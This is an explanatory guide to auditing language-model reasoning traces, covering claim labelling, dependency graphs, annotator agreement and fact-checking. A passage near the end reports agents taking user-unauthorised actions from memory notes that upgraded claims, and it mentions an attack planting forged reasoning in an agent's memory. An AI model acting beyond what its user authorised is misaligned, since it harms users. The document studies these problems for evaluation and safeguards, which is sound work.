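# Telling recited facts, applied conclusions and novel inferences apart in a language model's reasoning trace

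## The three kinds of step and what each must show

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. It answers a question by producing these words or fragments one after another. Many current models write at some length before they answer, restating the problem, trying an approach, checking a result, and perhaps dropping the approach and starting again. This text is called the reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, gives a very short example in which a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model names Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeatedly divides the last divisor by the remainder until nothing is left over. It writes out three divisions: 1071 is 2 × 462 with 147 left over,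 462 is 3 × 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is exactly 7 × 21. The answer is therefore 21.

Readers may see a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. Anthropic returns only a summary written by a different model, whereas DeepSeek R1 gives its full trace. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to decide how far to believe a trace, needs to know which of the two they are reading.

Traces tend to read well, which makes them hard to judge. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with R1's answers, half of them wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the correct ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the trace accepted 75.0% and 54.0%. The trace made people more likely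 to accept correct answers but did not help them reject wrong ones. Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they did not. They seem to have relied on a general impression of the trace, and Palod and colleagues suspect that traces persuade because they resemble an expert's step-by-step thinking. Each condition had 25 people, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest, at 46.9%, in a condition where people saw no trace but read arguments for and against the answer.

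Readers who judge a reasoning trace by general impression are especially likely to miss what it leaves out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in models' reasoning about moral scenarios with pictures, and showed 800 people one chain of reasoning each. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a premise or step removed. (They also reported errors in 15.5% of the clean chains, so some of that 39.4% is probably guesswork.) Participants' trust correlated strongly with their agreement with the model's verdict (0.82), and a confident tone made them less likely to spot errors. People may well read a proof more carefully than a moral judgment, but a missing step still gives them no text to object to.

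### Three kinds of claim

A reader can judge a trace claim by claim instead of giving the whole trace one verdict. A claim is a single statement that can be true, false or undecided by itself. Claims differ in the support they need, as an example from a bakery shows.

A **recited fact** is a claim the model reproduces from its training text or from a document the user supplies, and it rests on a source. An example is "A baker's dozen is thirteen", which nobody could work out from the words alone.

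An **applied conclusion** is a claim the model draws from stated premises using an established rule or method. An example is "The café ordered four baker's dozens, so the baker needs 52 rolls."

A **novel inference** is a claim whose link to its premises is not itself an established fact or rule, often because it joins different fields. For example, a trace might say, "Traffic lights on slip roads keep a busy motorway moving by letting cars on a few at a time, so a bakery that lets customers in a few at a time will serve more of them per hour." The claim about motorways may be right, but the conclusion about the bakery also requires that shoppers at a counter hold one another up in the way that cars do, which the trace doesn't state. A statement like this, which must hold for a novel inference to follow from its premises, is its bridging assumption.

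The three kinds of step differ in how one would answer a challenge to them. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin separated two challenges that people often confuse. "What have you got to go on?" asks for facts, which he called data. "How do you get there?" asks for what he called a warrant, something that licenses the step from those facts to the claim. In his example, the datum is that Harry was born in Bermuda, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the warrant, which the law supplies, is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject.

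Recited facts mostly serve as data. An applied conclusion has a warrant that people already accept. A novel inference also has data, but its warrant is the bridging assumption, which nobody has yet justified. Toulmin also remarked that people appeal to their data explicitly and to their warrants implicitly. If models write the same way, the warrant is both the part of a novel inference that most needs checking and the part most likely to be missing from the trace. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues were worst at noticing missing parts.

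| Kind of claim | What it must show | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recited fact | A trustworthy source for it | The source is missing, out of date or about something else |
| Applied conclusion | True premises, a valid rule, and the rule's conditions met in this case | A good rule in a case where one of its conditions fails |
| Novel inference | Evidence for the new link | A false or untested bridging assumption |

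Hitchcock's *Good Reasoning on the Toulmin Model* (2005) gives a fuller account of the first two rows. It lists seven sources of justified premises: direct observation, written records of it, memory, personal testimony, earlier good reasoning, expert opinion and authoritative reference works. None is infallible. Memory here means remembering what one has observed or experienced oneself. A language model has no such experience of bakeries, so its ability to produce the sentence about the baker's dozen does not count as memory. The backing has to come from whatever observation, expert or dictionary lies behind the text it learned from.

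Hitchcock sets four conditions for the reasoning itself. The grounds must be justified, they must include all the relevant information the reasoner could practically obtain, and the conclusion must follow by a justified warrant. Fourth, if the warrant has exceptions, the reasoner must be justified in assuming that none applies. This last condition is easy to forget because a rule with exceptions looks the same as a rule without them until an exceptional case occurs.

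The third row requires evidence that no citation about motorways can provide. The baker could get it by letting customers in in small groups on alternate Saturdays and counting the sales. Until somebody does this or tests the link another way, the right verdict on the claim is "undecided", not "false".

### Support and origin

So far we have discussed a claim's support, which is what makes it worth believing. A claim's origin is how the model came to write it, by recalling it or by working it out. We can't infer a claim's support from its origin, and four small cases show that neither recall nor fresh derivation is always safer.

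- A model recalls that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Any atlas supports the claim.
- A model recalls that the naked eye can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. Many books have repeated this, and it is false.
- A model works out that 52 rolls at 37 cents each cost 19.24 euros. Perhaps no text has ever contained that sum, and it is correct.
- A model works out that 1900 was a leap year, because four divides 1900. The derivation is just as fresh as the one about the rolls, but the calendar makes an exception of century years that 400 does not divide.

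The word "recited" suggests that the model recalled the claim, which a reader of the trace can rarely confirm. In practice, an auditor applies the label provisionally, because the claim is stated without premises and only a source could support it. The auditor records separately whether the model actually recalled it.

Philosophers of science have long drawn a similar line between the "context of discovery", in which someone conceives an idea, and the "context of justification", in which people test and defend it. They still disagree about how to draw the distinction and how much it matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the view that an idea's merit does not depend on how anyone arrived at it became widely accepted in the 19th century. Earlier writers such as Bacon and Newton thought that a proper method of discovery also validated what it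 found. The older view is partly right, because if a model reached a figure by running a reliable procedure, that is a reason to expect the figure to be right. But this reason depends on the procedure being reliable, and an auditor can check the procedure, or the figure, without knowing what went on inside the model.

A model can reach the same claim by recall or by inference. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of how models retrieve facts, considers a question about a concert by the rock band Oasis, to which the right answer is the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model may have the answer stored, or it may infer it from other stored facts: Oasis formed in Manchester, the Boardwalk was a famous club there in the 1990s, and it put on early gigs by emerging bands. These facts make the answer only plausible, since a city of that size has other clubs. In both cases, someone who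 wanted to be sure would look for a record of the concert. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also argues that thinking before answering helps models mainly by making stored facts easier to recall, so even a passage that reads like inference may be helping the model remember the answer.

Support determines whether to believe a step, but its origin matters too, mostly for predicting how the model will do on new problems. A correct solution that the model copied from its training text is little evidence of how it will handle a problem whose solution nobody has published. Origin also bears on whether the written steps helped produce the answer, which researchers discuss as faithfulness.

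### Grain and reference knowledge

Which of the three labels a piece of text gets depends partly on how finely the auditor divides the trace. If the whole trace about 1071 and 462 counts as one step, that step is an applied conclusion, that the greatest common divisor is 21. Divided once, the trace contains a recited fact (that Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors) and three divisions. The last division can be split further into 7 × 1 and 7 × 2, which most people recite from the times table. Anyone labelling steps therefore has to decide first how large a step should be. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), which sorts steps by categories from the study of human thinking, divides traces roughly into blocks of one coherent thought each.

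The choice matters most for judgments of novelty. Consider a new proof in which every line follows from earlier lines by a textbook rule. Each line is a recited fact or an applied conclusion, but it may be that nobody has proved the theorem or put those steps in that order before. In that case, the chain as a whole is novel. It needs no evidence beyond the derivation, because the accepted premises entail each line in turn, meaning that the line must be true whenever they are, and the last line is the theorem.

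By contrast, no accepted rule covers the bakery argument's link about shoppers and cars, however finely an auditor divides the argument. Dividing a surprising step further is therefore a fair first way to find out whether the surprise comes from the arrangement of familiar moves or from an assumption that still needs support.

The labels also depend on what the auditor takes as already established. Suppose researchers had measured queues in several hundred shops and found that admitting customers in small groups reliably speeds up service. For anyone who accepted those results, the advice to the baker would be an applied conclusion, with conditions to check, such as the size of the shop. To the baker, who has never heard of them, it would still seem like a novel inference. Calling a step novel is therefore incomplete unless the auditor names the body of knowledge used for the comparison and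 its date.

A sentence can change its role even within a fixed body of knowledge. Toulmin noted that the same English sentence may convey information in one situation and authorise a step in another. "A baker's dozen is thirteen" is information for a customer who asks what the phrase means, but in the calculation of the 52 rolls it is a rule for converting an order into a number.

### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

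*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a three-part division, which is similar to the one above but not the same. In the paper, memorization means reproducing a previously seen sequence of text almost exactly, an ability that usually survives only small changes of wording. Comprehension means association that holds up under paraphrase. One example is the question of where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. The association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option. Reasoning means searching for a connection between the concepts in the question and those in the answer through intermediate concepts.

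They make the last definition precise. A system that receives an input *x* passes through states *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁) and so on, choosing each operation *f* based on the state before it. It halts at the first state *s*ₖ for which a test *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) equals 1, which signals that it has reached the goal. Both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop must depend on what has happened so far, so having several steps is not enough.

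All three are ways of producing an answer, whereas recited facts, applied conclusions and novel inferences differ mainly in the support a claim needs. A step's category in one division therefore doesn't determine its category in the other. Nwadike and colleagues give, as one example of reasoning, a competition problem in which twelve letters are sorted into six random pairs, each forming a two-letter word. The task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The solution counts 10,395 possible pairings and 1,920 favourable ones, which gives 128/693. Finding that solution may take a real search, but every step in it is a standard piece of counting, and so an applied conclusion. The bakery argument is a novel inference, but a model could produce it with no search at all, from the loose association between two things that happen "a few at a time".

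The category that Nwadike and colleagues give an answer can also change with the model's training, even when the answer's support stays the same. They compare a model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The next problem may require reasoning from the first model but only comprehension from the second, or only memorization if the training text contained the problem itself. The solution is equally correct in all three cases.

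They do discuss something close to support, which they call validity and distinguish from faithfulness. A trace is valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the problem's domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. This is very nearly the right test for applied conclusions, but it helps an auditor less with a novel inference, because the domain may not yet have a rule that covers the step.

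## Turning a trace into a list of labelled claims

An auditor can look up a recited fact, redo an applied conclusion and ask what evidence there is for a novel inference. To choose between these checks they first have to separate the claims, and traces don't come sorted. A single sentence may hold a fact, a calculation and a guess, and the grounds for a claim may stand several paragraphs earlier or nowhere at all. Sorting a trace takes five steps:

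1. Cut the trace into single claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the trace.
3. Record its stated support, meaning the premises and earlier claims that the trace gives as its grounds.
4. Draw a graph of which claims rest on which.
5. Put a fixed series of questions to each claim and label it by the answers.

Suppose a baker tells a model that a café has ordered four baker's dozens of rolls at 37 cents each, and asks for the total price and a way to shorten the morning queue. The trace reads: "Four baker's dozens is 52 rolls, so they come to €19.24. Lights on slip roads usually keep a busy motorway moving by letting cars on a few at a time. The same trick would probably work here, so the shop would serve more people per hour." The finished list might look like this:

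| No. | Claim | Rests on | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The café ordered four baker's dozens of rolls | The baker's message | Recited fact |
| 2 | The rolls cost 37 cents each | The baker's message | Recited fact |
| 3 | A baker's dozen is thirteen | Nothing stated | Recited fact (unwritten) |
| 4 | The café ordered 52 rolls | 1, 3 | Applied conclusion |
| 5 | The café's order costs €19.24 | 2, 4 | Applied conclusion |
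| 6 | Lights on slip roads usually keep a busy motorway moving by letting cars on a few at a time | Nothing stated | Recited fact |
| 7 | Shoppers at a counter hold one another up in the way that cars do | Nothing stated | Bridging assumption (unwritten) |
| 8 | Letting customers in a few at a time would probably let the bakery serve more people per hour | 6, 7 | Novel inference |

The auditor has added the two unwritten claims, because the trace relies on them without stating them.

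### Cutting and rewriting

A workable rule is to split a sentence wherever one part could be right and another wrong. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) treats each sentence as one unit unless its clauses do different jobs. It splits "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" because the first half gives a result and the second announces a plan. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller units. It studies models solving grid puzzles, where a typical claim gives the value of one cell, so a finished 9 × 9 Sudoku takes 81 claims. An auditor rarely needs that much detail. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning errors, suggests that locating an error more finely is useful only when it changes what one can repair.

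If the auditor splits the trace too coarsely, one item on the list can contain several inferences. For example, if the auditor keeps the first sentence of the bakery trace whole and the price turns out wrong, the list won't show whether the error was in the count or the multiplication. Merging is more harmful when one of the merged parts is a novel inference. "Slip-road lights keep motorways moving, so letting customers in a few at a time will speed up the shop" can look well supported to a reader who finds a good source on motorways, even though the source covers only the first half.

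Rewriting can also lose qualifiers. Dropping "usually" makes the claim about slip roads false, since some motorways jam anyway, and dropping "probably" turns the model's guess about the bakery into an assertion. Words such as "if", "unless", "according to the customer" and "suppose" need the same care. In a proof by contradiction, the writer supposes something false in order to refute it. Lee and colleagues used language models to label 1,260 traces and found 161 passages that argued by contradiction, plus 2,514 in which the model assumed one option after another to see where each led. An auditor who dropped the word "suppose" would record many of these assumptions as errors. For the same reason, Berdoz and colleagues don't count a claim as wrong when the trace explicitly presents it as leading to a contradiction.

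Each claim should then make sense on its own. A reader who sees only "The same trick would probably work here" can't tell what "trick" or "here" refers to. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) used a program to replace pronouns with names before searching Wikipedia for evidence. Berdoz and colleagues had to find out whether each trace numbered the rows of its puzzle from 0 or from 1, because "row 3" means a different row in each case. Keeping the original sentence beside the rewritten one helps a second reader catch changes in meaning.

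Software can split a trace into claims, but it won't produce the same list every time. Berdoz and colleagues ran their extraction three times on the same trace and measured the overlap between runs, dividing the number of claims found in both runs by the number found in either. The average was between 0.79 and 0.98, depending on which model had written the trace. When other models did the extraction, it was sometimes as low as 0.65.

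### Stated support and the dependency graph

In the dependency graph, each claim is a point, and an arrow runs from *u* to *v* when *v* rests on *u*. A claim with several premises receives an arrow from each of them. Premises have to come before conclusions, so the arrows never form a loop. (An auditor who adds an unwritten premise places it before the claim that needs it.)

Berdoz and colleagues build this graph one claim at a time. They give a language model the claims already listed and the trace up to the new claim, and ask for one rule that leads from earlier claims to the new one. If the model finds no such rule, they treat the claim as directly stated. If it finds a rule but a premise is missing from the trace, they insert a placeholder for that premise.

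A placeholder can stand for a fact that is easy to look up or for a premise that no reference work will settle. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), which presents a system for checking answers against supplied passages, describes a question about the film for which Lauren Bacall's husband won his only Oscar. The passages include the facts that Humphrey Bogart won his for *The African Queen* and that he and Bacall starred in a radio series together, but not that they were married. Any biography supplies that missing fact. The bakery trace's missing premise, about shoppers holding one another up, is of the second kind. An auditor who writes out each missing premise can usually tell immediately which kind it is.

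A common mistake is to link every sentence to the one before it, which invents dependencies. In the bakery trace, the sentence about slip roads follows the one about the price but doesn't depend on it. Linking them would suggest that a wrong price undermines the advice about the queue. Yu and colleagues warn that this practice can make an isolated error look as if it had spread. Automatic extraction seems to miss dependencies more often than it invents them. When Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 of their extracted rule applications by hand, 151 were fully correct, and most of the faulty ones lacked a premise. A useful test is whether the later claim would lose any support if the earlier one were false. If the trace is too sketchy to tell, the auditor should record the link as unknown.

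The graph also helps an auditor decide where to start. The auditor can follow the arrows back from the final answer to find the claims it depends on, which may be a minority. Berdoz and colleagues found that about 43% of the claims supported the solution in a sample of correctly solved puzzles. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of the erroneous steps in their traces had no connection to the final answer, mostly because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% contributed to an answer that was correct anyway. A language model judged correctness, so the exact shares are uncertain, but an auditor short of time can reasonably leave the abandoned branches until last.

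The arrows record the support stated in the trace, which may differ from what influenced the model as it wrote. Lee and colleagues compared their graphs with a measure of influence, namely how much the model's predictions for a later step change when one step is hidden from it. This measure predicted the stated links hardly better than picking the nearest earlier steps.

### The labelling sequence

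Before labelling, the auditor names the body of knowledge that counts as established, and its date. Each item cut from the trace then goes through these questions in order:

1. Does it assert something that could be true or false? If not, as with a plan or a question, leave it off the list.
2. Does it only repeat an earlier claim? If so, link it to the first occurrence and give it no label of its own.
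3. Does the trace merely suppose it, for instance to derive a contradiction? If so, mark it as a supposition, and mark whatever rests on it as conditional.
4. Does it rest on premises, whether written or evidently missing? If not, label it a recited fact.
5. Does an established rule or method lead from premises like these to a claim like this? If so, write down the rule and label the claim an applied conclusion.
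6. Could one divide the step into smaller steps that established rules cover? If so, divide it and put each part through the questions again. If not, label it a novel inference and add its bridging assumption to the list.

Requiring the auditor to write down the rule behind each step does much to separate applied conclusions from novel inferences. The step from four baker's dozens to 52 rolls is easily labelled an applied conclusion, since the rule is multiplication. For the step from motorways to shops, the auditor can write down only something like "what works for cars works for shoppers", which is not in any textbook.

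A claim stated without any reasoning is harder to label. If the model had written only "Letting customers in a few at a time speeds up service", the auditor would have provisionally labelled it a recited fact and looked for a source. If the auditor found none, they would then ask what premises could support the claim and continue with the question about rules.

A claim's label determines which check to run, and the result of that check goes in a separate column. "1900 was a leap year, because four divides 1900" is false, but it is still an applied conclusion because it misapplies a known rule. Jacovi and colleagues also keep facts and logic apart. In their example, a model gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and California's as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures, so they count that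 step as logically correct. They had annotators make the two judgments in separate tasks, because checking a source and checking an inference require different kinds of attention.

A missing source means different things in different tasks. If the answer must come from a supplied document, Yu and colleagues count a claim the document doesn't support as a failure. In an open search, a claim may still be true even if no source is found, so the verdict is "undecided".

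### What existing schemes can express

Researchers have proposed several ways of labelling steps, mostly for purposes other than spotting new ideas. Jacovi and colleagues label whether a step is relevant, and then whether it needs an outside source (an "attribution" step), makes an inference from earlier steps (a "logical" step) or does both. These two types correspond closely to recited facts and applied conclusions. They mark a logical step correct if it can be inferred from the previous steps and incorrect otherwise, so a promising but untested idea would get the same mark as a mistake.

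SAFE uses the same two types, plus one for the final answer. Each step must state two things and a relation between them, such as "Carl Boese, country of origin, Germany". A checking program examines every step first for procedural faults, such as repetition or wandering off the topic, then for claims that the passages don't support, then for bad logic, and finally for a wrong conclusion. The definition of a "logical fallacy" includes any new relation that accepted rules cannot prove from what the model has already extracted. This definition is sensible when the passages are sure to contain the answer, but in a trace that proposes a research idea, it would classify every novel inference as an error.

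Berdoz and colleagues give each puzzle its own list of permitted rules and label a claim "stated" if no rule explains it. A novel inference could therefore be mislabelled as a recited fact. This does little harm in a puzzle, because a program can compare most claims with the known solution. Outside puzzles there is usually no known solution, so the mislabelled claim could pass as common knowledge.

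Lee and colleagues' scheme comes closest to the three labels. Its eight types of step include "fact" for knowledge that depends on nothing earlier in the trace, "reasoning" for anything the model infers, and "assumption" for a premise that the trace marks as possibly untrue. But "reasoning" covers deduction, generalising from cases and guessing at an explanation, so it would include both the calculation of 52 rolls and the inference from motorways to bakeries. Adding a field for the name of the rule would separate them.

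Yu and colleagues' scheme, UIPCA, records five kinds of failure: unsupported premises (U), invalid inferences (I), later steps that reuse an error (P), contradictions between the answer and the visible trace (C), and actions that break a policy fixed in advance (A). In one of their cases, a model gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1, and uses the wrong value in later products. The auditor records an invalid inference and its reuse, but no contradiction, because the final answer agrees with the faulty working.

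Yu and colleagues say the scheme closest to theirs is the earlier *Mirages of Logic*, which sorts errors into those of premise, operation, logic and conclusion. Neither scheme labels correct steps, so an auditor cannot use either to tell whether a sound-looking step was routine or new. UIPCA does let a field take the value "unknown" as well as "failure" or "no failure", which is needed for labelling novel inferences.

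| Scheme | Recited fact | Applied conclusion | Novel inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacovi and colleagues | Attribution step | Logical step | No label; counts as an incorrect logical step |
| Kwon and colleagues (SAFE) | Attribution step | Logical step | No label; counts as a logical fallacy |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Stated claim | Derived claim, with its rule | No label; may fall among stated claims |
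| Lee and colleagues | Fact | Reasoning | Also "reasoning" |
| Yu and colleagues (UIPCA) | Only if unsupported | Only if invalid | No label, but "unknown" is available |
| *Mirages of Logic* | Only as a premise error | Only as an error of operation or logic | No label |

Some schemes classify the kinds of thinking in a trace instead of its claims. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) labels traces with 28 elements from cognitive science, such as backtracking and abstraction. These labels don't show what support a claim needs, because a model can reach either a textbook result or a wild guess by backtracking.

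### How well labellers agree

If two people label the same trace and disagree, at least one of the labels is unreliable. Raw agreement can mislead, though, because two people who labelled steps "right" or "wrong" by tossing coins would still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

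In a small test for *Annotrace* (2026), a tool for labelling the steps of AI agents, two models agreed on 91% of 22 answers, with a kappa of 0.82. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, since (0.91 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.82. If two labellers each called 90% of steps applied conclusions and 10% novel inferences, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the steps, and 91% agreement would give a kappa of only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.50. Novel inferences are probably rare in most traces, so a labeller could score well on raw agreement while missing nearly all of them.

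Published agreement scores vary widely. Lee and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but also works with more than two labellers, and report 0.885 for types of step and 0.919 for the links between steps. Two members of the laboratory behind UIPCA labelled 334 steps and reached kappas of 0.653 for unsupported premises, 0.730 for invalid inferences and 0.858 for reuse. Jacovi and colleagues had five annotators judge each answer to general-knowledge questions, and got alphas of only 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones. They set aside 18% of the answers because, on at least one step, no three annotators chose the same label.

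The higher agreement figures come from easier conditions. Four of the *ReasoningFlow* authors did its labelling, on maths and science problems, and both they and the UIPCA labellers started from traces already divided into steps. Labellers who had to divide the traces themselves would probably agree less. Even the *ReasoningFlow* authors sometimes disagreed over whether a sentence was reasoning or planning, such as when the model wrote that it could use the midpoint formula to find a point. None of these studies asked labellers to tell an established rule from a new link, so agreement on that judgment could be lower still.

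Automatic labelling works better for steps than for links. Lee and colleagues compared models' labels with their own and scored them with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. The best score was 0.865 for types of step but only 0.646 for links, so a person should probably redraw at least the links that lead to the final answer.

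A small sample can make an automatic labeller look more reliable than it is. In a pilot for *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of whether written steps affect answers, an automatic judge agreed with a person on 91% of the cases from one dataset, but there were only 23 of these, all from an easy batch. In a larger sample of 234 cases of all kinds, agreement was 73.9%.

Labellers often know which of their labels are unreliable. In *VeriTrail* (2025), where people compared claims with news articles, agreement (alpha) dropped to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator reported being unsure. In *GRACE* (2026), annotators use a form to explain each error, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and flag steps for a second opinion if needed. An auditor could usefully copy all three features.

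When two labellers disagree over whether a step is an applied conclusion or a novel inference, treating it as novel is safer until one of them names the rule. Wrongly labelling a step as novel leads to an unnecessary search for evidence, which is less harmful than accepting an untested assumption because it was labelled as applied.

### Traces that carry their own labels

Much of this work is unnecessary if the model writes its trace as a labelled list from the start. SAFE instructs the model to write one small step at a time, end each step with a tag for its type, and cite the passage behind every factual step. A logical step may use only earlier steps and perform only one operation. The trace is then already divided into steps with their support stated, so a person or a theorem prover can examine them.

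Claims that cite a source still need checking. In one case, a model wrote that Lake Eden was in New York and cited a passage about Eden, a small community there. Another passage placed Lake Eden in Alberta, Canada. The model approved the step when it checked its own work, but a separately trained checker found the mistake. In another case, the model was asked which of two films had the director who died earlier. It correctly cited the dates on which two men died, but it left out the step linking each man to his film and answered with a director's name instead of a title.

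Kwon and colleagues measured self-checking more broadly, on 3,000 questions that each required several facts. Five fairly small models averaged 76.7% accuracy with no checking, 75.2% when they checked their own steps, and 85.6% with the separate checker. Self-checking lowered accuracy for four of the five and raised it for the other. Two stronger models, tested on 300 questions each, also did slightly worse when checking themselves. These results suggest that a model's approval of its own step adds little, though the most capable current models may be better at this. The figures also don't measure how often a model chose the right tag.

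It is also unclear whether the format reduces accuracy. All three conditions in the SAFE experiment used short typed steps, so the comparison can't show how the same models would have done if they had written freely. There is at least one reason to expect lower accuracy. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that a model makes much better use of its doubts once it has written them down, because each new word depends on the words before it. Remarks such as "Wait, is that correct?" may help it abandon a wrong line of reasoning, but the tags in SAFE have no place for such remarks or for guesses.

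Written doubts are also useful to the auditor. Lee and colleagues looked at steps on which a reasoning model had commented in its own trace. The steps were correct 78.1% of the time when the comment was approving, 66.2% when it was uncertain and 45.6% when it was negative. A negative comment is a good reason to check a step early, but approved steps still need checking, since about a fifth of them were wrong. A better format might therefore add a "conjecture" tag, with a field for the assumption that the conjecture needs, and leave room for doubts in plain words.

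Tags such as "recalled" or "worked out" would help less, since they concern only a step's origin.

### When a stored guess returns as a fact

Labels are useful only while they stay attached to their claims. Many AI agents keep a memory between tasks by having a model condense past conversations into short notes. Suppose one of these notes reduces the bakery trace to "Letting customers in a few at a time speeds up service". A week later, the agent retrieves the note in another trace and builds on it. The claim now has no visible premises and appears to have a source, so the labelling sequence would classify it as a recited fact.

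Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured a closely related problem, which they call authority collapse. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one version, the user stated a claim directly. In the other, the same claim came from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a third party's report or the assistant's suggestion, and the user never adopted it. Both versions might produce the note "The user lives in Seattle", but only the first would justify changing the user's profile.

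Zhan and colleagues tested seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes presented a claim as more authoritative than its source allowed. The remaining combination avoided this only because it stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models stored 26.0% of those claims and upgraded 17.8%, so about two thirds of the stored claims lost their original status. The proportion was similar when the researchers made sure that the models stored most of the claims (83.5% stored, 55.8% upgraded). When they also told the models to preserve the speaker, the degree of certainty and any endorsement, upgrades fell to 9.9%, with almost as many claims stored.

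The lost labels affected what agents did later. In 50.3% of cases on average, agents given an upgraded note with no label took an action that the user hadn't authorised. Zhan and colleagues then tested a complete system that found the message behind each note, labelled the note according to who had written that message, and saved the label with it. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero. Success on permitted tasks barely changed, from 39.7% without the labels to 40.0% with them.

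These experiments concern who said something and what it permits, and a claim can be true and still lack authority. They don't test whether a novel inference keeps its label in storage. The same cause probably applies to inferences, because condensing a conversation tends to keep what was said and drop how far anyone vouched for it. It is also unclear how often ordinary agents build on their own stored guesses. The only direct evidence Yu and colleagues found of agents reusing stored errors came from an attack that planted forged reasoning in an agent's memory.

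The precaution takes little effort in any case. A stored claim can keep any hedge such as "probably", along with its label, its verdict and a link to the claims it rests on. Anyone who later comes across the advice about the bakery can then follow the link back to the claim about the motorway and see that nobody has counted the customers yet.

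## Checking recited facts

Checking a recited fact means finding evidence outside the model that confirms or contradicts it. The check has five steps:

1. Isolate the claim, keeping its qualifiers and its date.
2. Turn it into a question that doesn't contain the answer.
3. Retrieve a source that could settle the question.
4. Judge whether the source supports the whole claim.
5. Return a verdict of supported, contradicted or undecided, along with the source and the date of the check.

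### From claim to verdict

The bakery trace contains one fact that most readers would have to look up: "Lights on slip roads usually keep a busy motorway moving by letting cars on a few at a time." A source might confirm that the lights help but not that they help by spacing out the cars. In the error analysis for *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), an automatic checker repeatedly accepted statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. Splitting a claim can remove context from its parts, so *The Warrant Gap* (2026) scores the retrieved evidence against the full claim again. An auditor can also search for evidence on each part and then judge the full claim.

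Searching for a claim in its own words, such as "the Great Wall is visible from the Moon", will find plenty of pages that repeat it. A neutral question, such as "What can astronauts see from the Moon?", is more likely to find a first-hand account. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) used a stricter method to check encyclopedia articles that models had written from memory. They searched using only the name of each article's subject, so nothing else the model had written could influence which evidence came back.

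Checking a recited fact may take more than one source. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, use the made-up claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three passages: one stating that Mira founded Acme, one that she was born in Alder, and one that Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the content word "France" with the claim, so a search for the claim's words could easily miss it.

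The auditor then compares the source with the exact wording of the claim. An evaluation of the lights on one motorway would support "sometimes" but not "usually". A page that describes the lights without measuring their effect would support neither, however well it matches the search. If good sources disagree, the auditor should record them and mark the claim "undecided".

### Why a missing source doesn't make a claim false

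When a search finds nothing, the claim may be false, true but unrecorded, or recorded somewhere the search didn't reach. Saeed and Razniewski checked claims that GPT-5-mini had written about subjects with a Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and lacked the information to settle 30.5%. A checker with only the labels "supported" and "not supported" would have made the model look wrong about 31.7% of the time.

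Some of the unsettled claims are surely false, but the search doesn't show which ones. The proportion of false claims could well be higher than among the settled ones, since models may be more likely to invent details on points that few people have written about.

When a source is meant to be complete, a claim's absence from it is evidence that the claim is false. For example, someone whose name is missing from the official list of Nobel laureates has not won a Nobel Prize.

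A checker can also return "undecided" when it has all the evidence it needs. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a fairly small open model on 293 claims from three standard collections, at first with a small store of passages that human annotators had selected. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had been able to settle. The model had received the complete evidence for 33 of these. The model itself left 15 of the 33 undecided, and for the other 18 it gave a verdict that an automatic consistency rule overturned.

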